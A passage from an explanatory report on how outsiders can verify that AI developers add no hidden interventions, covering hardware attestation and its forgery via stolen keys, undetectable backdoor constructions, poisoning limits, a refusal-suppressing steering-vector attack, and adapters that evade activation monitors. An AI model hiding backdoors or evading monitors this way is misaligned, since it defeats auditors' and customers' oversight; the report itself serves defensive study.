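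Such a wrapper could also support a scope claim. It would count all requests and all triggers, and the hardware would sign the totals each month. The developer might run several machines and publish only the most favourable count, so the attestation for each answer should identify the counter that includes it. The developer could also send itself millions of harmless requests to lower the percentage that trigger the filter. Also publishing the number of triggers would make this less useful. As with zero-knowledge proofs, the attestations for individual answers should leave out whether the filter fired.

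The developer can instead keep the whole program secret and have an auditor vouch for its hash. The auditor reads the source code, compiles it, and signs a statement such as "the program with this hash changes nothing unless its filter fires". In the system by Duddu and colleagues, an endorser similarly certifies which properties each program may attest to. In the one by Chantasantitam and colleagues, the verifier gets reference values from a trusted authority.

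Attestation lets customers check that the program the auditor read is still the one answering them. Without it, an auditor who inspects a system on Monday can't know what the developer runs on Tuesday. But any change to the program, even a harmless one, produces a new hash, so a developer that updated its software every week would need 52 reviews a year. Customers would also depend on the auditor's skill and independence.

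Attested tests don't require anyone to read the code. They suit effect claims because the TEE can run the same questions with the safeguard on and off and publish only the difference in results. Schnabl and colleagues didn't test this use, but their protocol could support it if the program let the auditor's code control the safeguard.

Detecting small effects would require large tests. Suppose a developer claimed that a safeguard lowered scores on unrelated programming tasks by less than half a percentage point, and the model normally solved 60% of them. Detecting a drop of that size would take about 150,000 answers from each version, if each answer came from a different task. At 500 tokens per answer, this would cost about $8,700 at the prototype's TEE price, or $180 at its GPU price. Testing both versions on the same tasks would reduce the number of answers needed.

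Like black-box queries, attested tests would probably miss a rare intervention that nobody had described, or one that switched off when it detected a benchmark. Keeping the questions secret makes a benchmark harder to detect, but the questions in a test such as MMLU are already public.

| Method | What outsiders learn | Whom they trust besides the hardware companies | Claims it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
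| Publish the wrapper | When the secret parts can act | People who have read the public code | Presence and scope |
| Have an auditor vouch for the hash | The auditor's description of the program | The auditor | Presence, scope and narrow absence claims |
| Attest to test results | Scores for the hashed system | Whoever chose the test | Effect |

Like zero-knowledge proofs, all three methods can also support a uniformity claim if customers find the same measurement and commitments in their attestations and the program does not treat some accounts differently.

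### Chip makers, hosts and stolen keys

With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon runs the machine and also signs the attestation, so a verifier must trust Amazon for both. With Intel and AMD processors, the chip maker vouches for the hardware, while another company may own the machine. If the audit uses a protected GPU, the verifier must also trust Nvidia. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' TEEs so that each verifier can choose which one to trust. This makes a result harder to fake but weakens secrecy, because one compromised TEE could leak the weights and the test questions.

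Attestation depends on the manufacturers' signing keys staying inside the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic listed forged attestations as a risk in June 2025. That October, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. They also showed that an attacker could use such keys to run AI workloads without protection on Nvidia GPUs while appearing to run them in protected mode. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap and fairly simple, though the attacker also needs control of the operating system.

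A developer with a stolen key could run any program and sign the measurement of the one it claims to run, and the user's checks would all succeed. Zero-knowledge proofs of inference don't have this weakness because they don't rely on a secret key inside a chip.

The manufacturers replied that they had never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for not planning a fix, as it does for an earlier attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. AMD made an exception in December 2025, when it released firmware updates as an extra precaution against another flaw that requires physical access, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. When an administrator could exploit a flaw through software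 alone, AMD treated it as an ordinary vulnerability, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes released or planned.

This policy makes some sense for a customer worried about hackers or a rogue administrator at a cloud company with well-guarded buildings. It is less reassuring when the customer wants to check the developer itself. A developer with its own data centre has unlimited physical access to the machines and may have a reason to misuse it. Attestations are more convincing when the developer rents machines in a cloud company's building, because to reach them it would need that company's help or have to break in.

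However, an attestation from an Intel or AMD chip doesn't normally show where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a related weakness in attested connections, which researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found. A user's computer can check a genuine server and then, without noticing, send its data to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems include Private Processing, which Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp.

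Signing each question and answer gives a verifier some protection against such a diversion. The compromised machine could still read her question and write a reply, but it couldn't produce a valid attestation for that reply without a stolen key, because the honest program signs only the answers it generates itself.

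## Whether a developer can prove that nothing hidden was added

Proofs of inference and attestations can show that an answer came from a fixed set of files. To prove that nothing hidden was added, a developer would also have to show that those files contain no undeclared intervention. If a developer can store an intervention in the model's weights, and for some models can do so in a way that no efficient test would reveal, then a verifier can't rule out every hidden change by testing or inspecting the finished model.

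Weights can hold an intervention, since a developer can merge an adapter into them. Steering usually happens while the model runs, but *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) describes an attack called SteerEdit that turns it into a permanent weight change. The claim that tests can fail needs more care, because it rests on theorems about particular kinds of model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

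A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. "Undetectable" means, as it does for watermarks, that no efficient program can tell such classifiers from honestly trained ones.

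One of their constructions adds a signature checker to a finished classifier. In the toy signature scheme with public key (33, 3) and private key 7, the signature on 4 is 16. If everything in an application except the last two digits of the loan amount hashes to 4, the company tells the applicant to request $20,016 instead of $20,000. The classifier cubes 16, divides by 33, and approves the loan because the remainder, 4, matches the hash. With a real signature scheme, the bank would have to forge a signature to find any input that triggers the backdoor.

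This construction works for any classifier if one-way functions exist, but the theorem applies only if the bank just sends inputs and reads the results. If the bank opened the file, it might notice the signature checker but still couldn't trigger it.

Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer of cosines, which computes

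*h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )*

The weights *gᵢ* are random, and training adjusts only the *wᵢ*. The company draws the *gᵢ* so that adding a secret pattern *s* to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of every term and therefore the decision.

For example, let *g₁* be (0.2, 0.3) and *g₂* be (0.9, 0.6), with every *w* equal to 1 and every *b* equal to 0. For the input (1, 0), the cosines are 0.31 and 0.81, and their positive total means "approve". Adding the secret pattern (1, 1) to the input changes the cosines to −0.31 and −0.81, and their negative total means "reject". Anyone could find the pattern here, because each pair of weights adds up to a whole number plus one half. With many more dimensions and a little noise, telling these weights from ordinary random ones is as hard as certain lattice problems, which also underlie much of the cryptography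 designed to resist quantum computers.

The company can follow an agreed training procedure on agreed data and still plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. But the backdoor gives the company less power than it seems to. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better.

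### From small networks to deployed models

Later researchers have extended the theorems to larger models, with some restrictions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the method is far too inefficient to use, and even models without a backdoor must contain scrambled circuits.

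*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes hiding a backdoor in an ordinary pre-trained image classifier by adding a faint signal to some of the weights and covering it with random noise. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable compares the backdoored model with a copy that has only the noise. It relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of noticing that a cloud of points spreads slightly further in one direction when that direction involves only a few coordinates. Someone with the original weights could therefore see that they had changed, but not whether the change included a backdoor. On a standard set of small images, the backdoor's trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing.

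The backdoor by Bogdanov and colleagues works in deep networks and makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power can detect it only slightly better than by guessing. If the first layer compresses *n* input numbers to *m*, the inspector's advantage over guessing is roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives an advantage of 0.1, so the backdoor is well hidden only if the compression is strong. The first layer also has to stay random, whereas developers train the first layer of an ordinary language model.

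| Backdoor | Models covered | What the inspector can see | What the hiding relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker, 2022 | Any classifier | Answers | One-way functions |
| Random cosines, 2022 | One hidden layer with random weights | Weights and training data | Lattice problems |
| Obfuscated circuits, 2024 | Language models that already contain such circuits | Weights | Indistinguishability obfuscation |
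| Sparse signal, 2026 | Image classifiers with added noise | Weights | Sparse PCA |
| Random first layer, 2026 | Deep networks with whole-number inputs and limits on how later layers stretch distances | Weights | No hardness assumption |

The theorems about visible weights don't cover language models trained in the ordinary way, so they don't prove that a hidden change to Claude would escape inspection. However, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of detection methods, found that some could flag a poisoned model but none reliably exposed the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out the trigger for a hidden behaviour they already knew, and succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

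The theorems therefore imply that, if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no test can pass every clean model and fail every backdoored one. This limit applies to a verifier who starts with the finished model. A developer might still be able to prove something about how it made the model, or restrict itself to a design that leaves less room for hiding things.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

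A customer may not need to find a backdoor if she can stop it from working. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Suppose a program *P* should add numbers modulo 10 but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, perhaps including 3 + 4. Instead of asking for *x* + *y* directly, the customer picks a random number *u* and computes

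*P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u))*

With *u* = 5, she asks for 3 + 5 and gets 8, asks for 4 − 5 and gets 9, then asks for 8 + 9 and gets 7, the right answer. The program never receives the question 3 + 4. Each round calls the program three times, so a round gives a wrong answer at most 45% of the time, and the majority answer over many rounds is almost certainly right.

The team proved similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, and for a class of yes-or-no tasks that includes shallow decision trees. Their assumptions are about the task, so the results hold however malicious the model is. The customer doesn't need the weights, but she does need a way to replace her question with random ones whose answers she can combine. The paper gives no such method for open-ended tasks such as designing a chip.

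Other remedies are less dependable. The 2022 paper proposes averaging a classifier's results over many slightly altered copies of the input. This cancels a backdoor triggered by changes smaller than those alterations, but a developer that knows how far the customer will alter the input can design a backdoor that needs larger changes. Further training may not help, because a developer can rewrite any network as an equivalent one that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoor in some settings but not reliably.

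A remedy that works protects the customer, but it doesn't show whether the model had a backdoor, so the developer can't use it as evidence that there was none.

### A withdrawn safeguard

Developers could instead prove a weaker claim that addresses part of the same worry. A withdrawn safeguard is a hard case for any such claim. Suppose a developer secretly uses a filter and a steering vector to weaken a model's answers about chip design, then announces after complaints that it has removed both. Before removing them, it could have fine-tuned the model on mediocre answers about chip design, so that the new weights produce similarly weak answers without either one.

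Outsiders can't rule out that something hidden was added to Fable 5. The changelog in Anthropic's system card records that the company "updated the behavior of these safeguards" and removed a footnote about the alignment properties of models with the earlier version. Nothing in the card suggests that Anthropic trained the old behaviour into the weights, but it contains no evidence a reader could use to check.

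A tester's main difficulty is that she has no unweakened model to compare the answers with. She can trigger this behaviour herself, because it has to respond to ordinary questions about chip design, whereas an undetectable backdoor depends on a trigger that nobody else can find. With Fable 5, however, she would seldom see the model's own answers, because a visible classifier now blocks such questions or sends them to Opus 4.8.

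### The same pipeline for everyone

A developer can support its claim that every customer gets the same model by attaching to each answer a proof of inference or an attestation that matches one published commitment. Customers can then detect whether the developer is targeting particular accounts, as long as they can see every input to the computation and would notice an account number among them.

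The developer needs to publish the commitment in one place. If it sent commitments to customers privately, it could send the targeted customers a different one, and all their checks would still succeed. Fable 5's original safeguard affected fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If a developer targeted 0.1% of customers this way, about 3,000 randomly chosen customers would have to compare their commitments to have a 95% chance of including a targeted one.

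A rule that depends on the prompt passes every check. For example, if the committed model weakens any answer about splitting training across 512 chips, it does so for every customer, so the claim of uniformity is true. A rule based only on the prompt can still single out one company, because computer code in prompts often contains a company's name or the path to a folder on its servers. A developer could also give a favoured customer a signed phrase that switches the weakening off, and nobody else could find it.

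Uniformity is more useful between a customer and an auditor, who may otherwise see different versions of a model. Anthropic says its external evaluators test "different iterations of our model", including some without harmlessness training. Its expert tests of chemical and biological risk used an earlier version. The company expected the final version to have similar capabilities but didn't compare the two directly. Tests on such versions can measure what a model could do if misused, but they are poor evidence about interventions in the version on sale.

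In the withdrawn-safeguard case, a simple uniformity check would pass even if the developer had moved the behaviour into the weights, since every customer would get the same weakened model. Customers could learn more from commitments made before the withdrawal. Suppose the developer had committed separately to the weights, the filter and the steering vector. If the commitment to the weights stayed the same after the developer dropped the other two, the developer couldn't have moved the behaviour into the weights at that point, though the weights might have contained it from the start.

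The developer could provide some evidence about that possibility by extending the claim to its own staff. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, a critic quoted by Goldman, objected that Anthropic allows itself to use its top model for frontier AI research while hindering others. If staff demonstrably used the same weights as customers, a weakness trained into those weights would also hurt the company's own research. A secret phrase in the staff's prompts could still restore the full-strength answers, so the commitment would also have to cover the staff's standing instructions.

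### Weights from a declared training run

A provenance claim is the claim that the served weights came from a declared training run. The developer proves that

*W = Train(D, ρ)*

where *Train* is the declared procedure, *D* the committed data and *ρ* the random numbers used in training. Existing zero-knowledge systems can prove fine-tuning or training for models with up to 13 billion parameters, at least in part.

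A verifier has to check the random numbers as carefully as the data. In the cosine network, the company could have planted the backdoor through the random numbers and still proved that it followed the right procedure on the right data. The deep-network backdoor by Bogdanov and colleagues also differs from honest training only in the random first layer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, that the developer prove it drew them correctly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

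A developer and an auditor can use a hash commitment to choose a random number together. Suppose the developer commits to 7 without revealing it. The auditor then announces 5, the developer reveals its 7, and they add the two modulo 10 to get 2. The developer had to commit before it knew the auditor's number, and the auditor chose without seeing the developer's, so neither could steer the result. A real protocol would generate a long random seed in the same way.

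Even with the procedure and the random numbers settled, the developer could still hide something in the data. Kaneko (2026) proved a limit on how secret the trigger for such a change can be, in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose a developer needs 1,000 examples, each labelled as a trigger or not, to teach a model a secret trigger rule. Anyone else with 1,000 labelled examples can repeat the training and use the resulting model to recognise triggers. If the rule were too hard to learn from examples, the developer's own training would have failed too.

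Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. The theorem assumes that the secret rule affects only the labels, so it doesn't cover a developer who also designs the training inputs around the secret. It also assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggers, and access to the weights doesn't provide those.

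Reading the data may not reveal its effect either. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* describes an attack that replaces 4–6% of the tokens in the texts used to make a steering vector. The vector keeps its intended effect on harmless prompts but also suppresses refusals. A proof that the vector came from those texts would be valid, but it would not reveal that the vector suppresses refusals.

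Provenance could largely settle the withdrawn-safeguard case if the developer proved that it made the new weights by running a short fine-tuning run on the old ones. An auditor would then only have to search the fine-tuning data for mediocre answers about chip design. An auditor with access to both sets of weights could also examine the differences between them. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes a method for finding behaviours that fine-tuning added to a known base model, without using the training data.

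If the old weights are also in doubt, the proof has to start from the beginning of training. It would then cover far more data than an auditor could read, and she would also have to notice what was missing. A developer can make a model worse at chip design by leaving good material on the subject out of the training data. Filtering is normal practice, and Anthropic says it filters its own data with methods that include classification. Goldwasser and colleagues expect provenance to be considerably harder to use when the company supplies expertise as well as computing power, because the customer then has no agreed procedure to check against. This applies to Claude, since Anthropic designs the whole training process.

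### A limit on what an adapter can read

A developer can also prove that a secret change to a public model stays within stated limits. Dahlem and Vieira built ServeGuard for publishers that sell adapters for open-weight models and want to keep part of each adapter secret. A customer may run a safety monitor that watches some of the model's activations, but a malicious adapter could respond to a signal the monitor can't see.

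In each attention layer of a language model, queries and keys determine which earlier tokens affect the current one, and values determine what information those tokens contribute. A monitor that checks only queries and keys misses any change in the activations that leaves both the same, even though that change may still alter the values.

Let the matrix *M* describe what the monitor sees and let the adapter be *BA*, where *A* reads the activations and *B* writes the result. ServeGuard requires the publisher to build *A* so that

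*A = CM*

for some secret matrix *C*. If the monitor can't see a change *d*, then *Md* = 0, and therefore *BAd* = *BCMd* = 0. The adapter adds no response to anything hidden from the monitor. Any response that remains comes from the public base model, and customers can calculate it themselves.

Suppose a token has two activations and the monitor reads only the first, so *M* = (1, 0). An adapter with *A* = (3, 0) satisfies the rule *A* = *CM* with *C* = 3. An adapter with *A* = (3, 2) also reads the second activation, so no value of *C* satisfies the rule. The publisher commits to *A* and *C*, then proves in zero knowledge that *A* − *CM* gives zero when multiplied by each of ten random vectors. An adapter that breaks the rule passes this arithmetic check with a probability of about 1 in 2¹³⁰, not counting the risk that the usual cryptographic assumptions fail.

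Proving this for one layer of GPT-2 took 6.4 seconds, or 48 seconds with the commitment. For all 12 layers, it took about nine minutes, and checking the proofs took 4.1 seconds. The publisher needs to prove this only once per adapter, because the proof depends on the weights, not the customer's prompts.

Dahlem and Vieira chose to restrict the adapter because looking for suspicious weights didn't work. In GPT-2, the monitor of one attention head misses 640 of 768 dimensions. By a standard measure, an honestly trained adapter had 88% of its weight in those dimensions and a random one had 91%, so a large share doesn't indicate malice. They also built an adapter that used a hidden signal to change the score of a chosen word by 31 times its natural variation. The check rejected this adapter, and restricting it to the dimensions the monitor covers removed the effect.

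On a model with half a billion parameters, adapters restricted to reading only a quarter of the dimensions kept 98–99% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. The choice of monitor hardly affected this figure, but it greatly affected how much of the base model's own response to hidden signals remained hidden. One monitor left none of that response hidden, another left 43%, and a randomly chosen one left 89%. A publisher could therefore have a valid proof for a monitor that misses most of this response.

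The proof covers only the value calculation and doesn't show that a server runs the approved adapter. It also doesn't rule out harmful behaviour that depends on something the monitor can see. Dahlem and Vieira demonstrated this with an adapter that passed every check even though its effect was seven times as strong on a trigger prompt as on other prompts.

Because of that limit, satisfying ServeGuard's rule wouldn't prove that a company had withdrawn a safeguard. Suppose a company serves an open model with its own adapter and says it no longer weakens answers about chip design. The subject of a question is usually easy to detect from a model's activations, so the adapter could respond to it through directions the monitor observes and still satisfy the rule. The company would do better to serve the public weights with no adapter and prove that it does. Anthropic can't use either approach for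 Claude, because both compare the served model with a base model that everyone can download.

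## Auditors with privileged access under confidentiality

An auditor given access inside a company can look directly for an undeclared intervention. She can read a filter's code, count how often it fired and ask the engineers why they built it, then publish her conclusions while keeping the details secret. This arrangement, called structured access, lets chosen outsiders examine secret material under agreed limits on use and publication. Everyone else has to trust the auditor, and what she can establish depends on what the developer lets her see.

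### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) divides access into four main kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers the weights and activations and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers source code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results. As of January 2024, the publicly known outside audits of the leading proprietary models had relied on black-box access and a few documents.

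Many hidden interventions act outside the weights, so it also matters which parts of the deployed system the auditor can reach.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Claims it helps to check | What she takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Compare answers across accounts and dates | Uniformity, large effects | That the developer doesn't recognise her tests |
| Queries without safeguards | Compare answers with an intervention on and off | Effect | That the switch turns off everything |
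| Logs | Count affected requests | Scope, and presence in a given answer | That the log is complete and accurate |
| Weights and activations | Rerun answers and examine the model's internal state | Presence and narrow absence claims | That customers get the same weights |
| Code, documents and staff | Trace a request through every step | Uniformity and narrow absence claims | That the running code matches the code she read |

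Auditors with deeper access still need to query the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the answers show how the system behaves in practice. An auditor who studied only the weights would miss every safeguard that separates Fable 5 from Mythos 5. But Casper and colleagues point out that queries alone don't let an auditor examine a filter separately from the model behind it.

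An auditor who could switch the safeguards off would have the unmodified model that outside testers of Fable 5 lacked. But if an undeclared steering vector stayed on in both versions, comparing them would not reveal it.

White-box access can provide some evidence that a model doesn't do something. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics, an example Casper and colleagues use. Queries only let her collect cases in which the answers don't change, but with access to the activations she can train a small classifier to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. She could test in the same way whether the activations distinguish one company's employees from another's. A failed classifier isn't proof, because the activations may contain the information in a form the classifier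 can't detect, and for some kinds of model a developer could hide a backdoor from any efficient test.

Access to code and staff is most useful for showing an auditor where to look. In the experiments by Lamerton and Roger, auditors needed to know whom a secretly loyal model favoured, and an engineer could tell them that. If several people had built and maintained a hidden safeguard, they would all have to keep quiet or lie to the auditor to conceal it.

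Developers worry that auditors will leak what they see. To reduce this risk, a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors analyse them through a special interface. The auditors could write their tests on a mock model, and the developer would run them on the real one. But deciding which results are safe to release is hard, because the products of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct the weights.

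Another option is for auditors to work in a secure room on the developer's premises under non-disclosure agreements. Casper and colleagues compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. They add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Auditors can also run tests inside trusted hardware without seeing the weights.

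### Assurance levels

Audits with such different access deserve different amounts of confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish them. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

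Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend AAL-2, in which auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. At AAL-1, an auditor might confirm that Anthropic's records supported its 0.03% estimate for Fable 5. Verifying a general claim that there are no hidden interventions would need something close to AAL-4, because a developer that hid an intervention from users could also keep it out of the records.

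The proposal also warns against abstraction errors, in which an auditor tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. An auditor who checked Fable 5's weights and then vouched for the service would be making this error. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release can miss problems that arose earlier, and that they don't cover the company's procedures and controls. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but such tests can't cover a filter or a hidden prompt that the company adds later.

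Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the proposal. These organisations already assess AI companies, so they have an interest in such audits becoming more common.

### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

Two companies have recently let outside assessors work on their premises. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators are supposed to see that material and report their conclusions.

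OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares Anthropic's terms with those in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Limited to an agreed scope, in a secure on-site environment |
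| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems |
| People and time | Six staff, ongoing | Six people for four months from Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information |
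| Independence | No equity, and no financial or operational dependence on the company | Disclosure of conflicts, and cooling-off periods |

Some details of METR's position come from *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes Anthropic's terms. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic may redact certain categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

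OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team will study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Neither project would check a claim about how often a filter acts on customers' requests. METR's broader access at Anthropic comes closer to allowing such a check, because its staff could ask to see the filter and its logs.

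NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said outsiders would get "employee level" access, and that safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI hasn't met Altman's pledge of 12 September, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything.

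Payment can also influence auditors. In financial auditing, the company under audit pays the auditor, who therefore has a reason to keep the client happy. Anthropic's condition that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially addresses this in principle. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all financial relationships, and they call for urgent work on other ways of paying for audits. They also recommend standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors.

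Auditors with privileged access have already found problems in developers' internal systems. A METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal security and agent-monitoring systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR reported that a three-week test at OpenAI had also revealed gaps in its internal monitoring. Customers can't query these systems, and even extensive prompting of the public models would have taught them little about these problems.

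### Rerunning logged answers

An auditor with the weights can check individual answers by recomputing them. She takes a question and answer from the developer's log, runs the declared model on the question with the same random seed, and measures how much the logged answer differs from the model's output.

The auditor feeds the question and the logged answer into the model together and gets the scores for every position in a single pass, so she doesn't need to generate the answer again. The model scores each position based on the logged words before it, so one mismatch doesn't distort the scores that follow. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that such a pass typically handles three to ten times as many tokens per second as ordinary generation.

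*DiFR* gives a way to measure the deviation. Many servers choose a token by using the seed to generate a random number *g* for every token in the vocabulary, then writing the token with the highest value of *z + Tg*, where *z* is the token's score and *T* the temperature. With *g* drawn from a suitable distribution, this gives every token its usual probability. The auditor can regenerate the same random numbers. If she gets token *i* but the log contains token *j*, the deviation is

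*δ = (zᵢ + Tgᵢ) − (zⱼ + Tgⱼ)*

In the earlier example, "fast", "quick" and "rapid" had scores of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose *T* is 1 and the seed gives the random numbers 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4. The totals are 2.2, 2.5 and 0.4, so the declared model outputs "quick". If a hidden steering vector raised the score of "rapid" to 2.5, its total would be 2.9 and the server would output "rapid". The auditor, using the declared model, would still get "quick" and would record a deviation of 2.1, the difference between the declared model's totals for "quick" (2.5) and "rapid" (0.4).

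Small deviations also occur in honest answers because of rounding differences. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which one model produced 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, although it always chose its top-scoring token. The auditor therefore first measures the deviations in answers from trusted machines, then flags a logged answer only if its average deviation is unusually large compared with those.

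In the *DiFR* experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the seed was shared, and those that differed usually had only two or three plausible alternatives. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model with weights rounded to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. A second method, which compares compressed copies of the activations, needed only two tokens. However, it shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model generated it, so a developer could write any answer and then calculate matching activations.

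Subtler changes are harder to detect. On the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the token method had difficulty detecting a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the comparison allowed for different types of GPU. Rounding differences between GPUs might also mask a weak steering vector, so an auditor should use the same hardware and software as the developer where possible.

Rinberg and colleagues studied recomputation for a different purpose, which was to stop an intruder from smuggling a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in ordinary answers. They tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 chat prompts. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the check reduced the amount of information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5% of the original, so stealing the weights would take at least 200 times as long.

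In the experiments with the 30-billion-parameter model, about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens got the most suspicious possible score. If these false alarms were spread evenly, about 39% of 500-token answers would contain at least one. An auditor therefore couldn't accuse a developer based on a single odd token, and an intervention that changed only one word per answer could go unnoticed.

Recomputation can reveal a swapped model, an undeclared adapter or a steering vector. It can also reveal a rewritten prompt, but only if the log contains the customer's original words. If the server logs the rewritten prompt instead, the rerun will match. For a declared intervention, the auditor can recompute each answer with the intervention on and off and see which result matches the original. This would let her check presence claims about individual answers, and a scope claim if she repeats the test on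 a random sample.

The method can expose watermarks that no outside test could detect, including those made with a second, customer-specific key, which VOW and PVMark can't rule out. If a secret key altered the choice of words, the text would differ from what the declared seed produces. As with proofs of inference, though, the seeds have to come from a source the developer can't control. Otherwise the developer could assign each customer a recognisable set of seeds.

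A developer could still hide some information in a model's answers. In a simplified model, Rinberg and colleagues assume that rounding leaves two acceptable choices at 2% of tokens. A 500-token answer would then contain about ten such choices, enough in principle to sort customers into 1,024 groups. The number would probably be lower in practice, because a developer that always picked the less likely option would stand out.

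The check also catches accidental changes. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a bug that had prevented its servers from choosing the most likely tokens. According to *DiFR*, some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and the bug went undetected for weeks. A developer that denied making hidden changes during those weeks would have been sincere but wrong about what its customers were getting.

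Like a proof of inference, recomputation can't reveal an intervention that the developer trained into the declared model's weights.

### The limit from 10,000 clean answers

Suppose an auditor reruns 10,000 randomly chosen answers from the logs and finds no undeclared intervention. If an intervention had affected 0.03% of the logged answers, she would have had only about a 5% chance of missing it. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that undeclared interventions affected no more than about 0.03% of them. In general, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of answers rerun.

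That is also the share of traffic Anthropic estimated for Fable 5's original safeguard. The auditor would need 100,000 clean answers to lower the limit to 0.003%.

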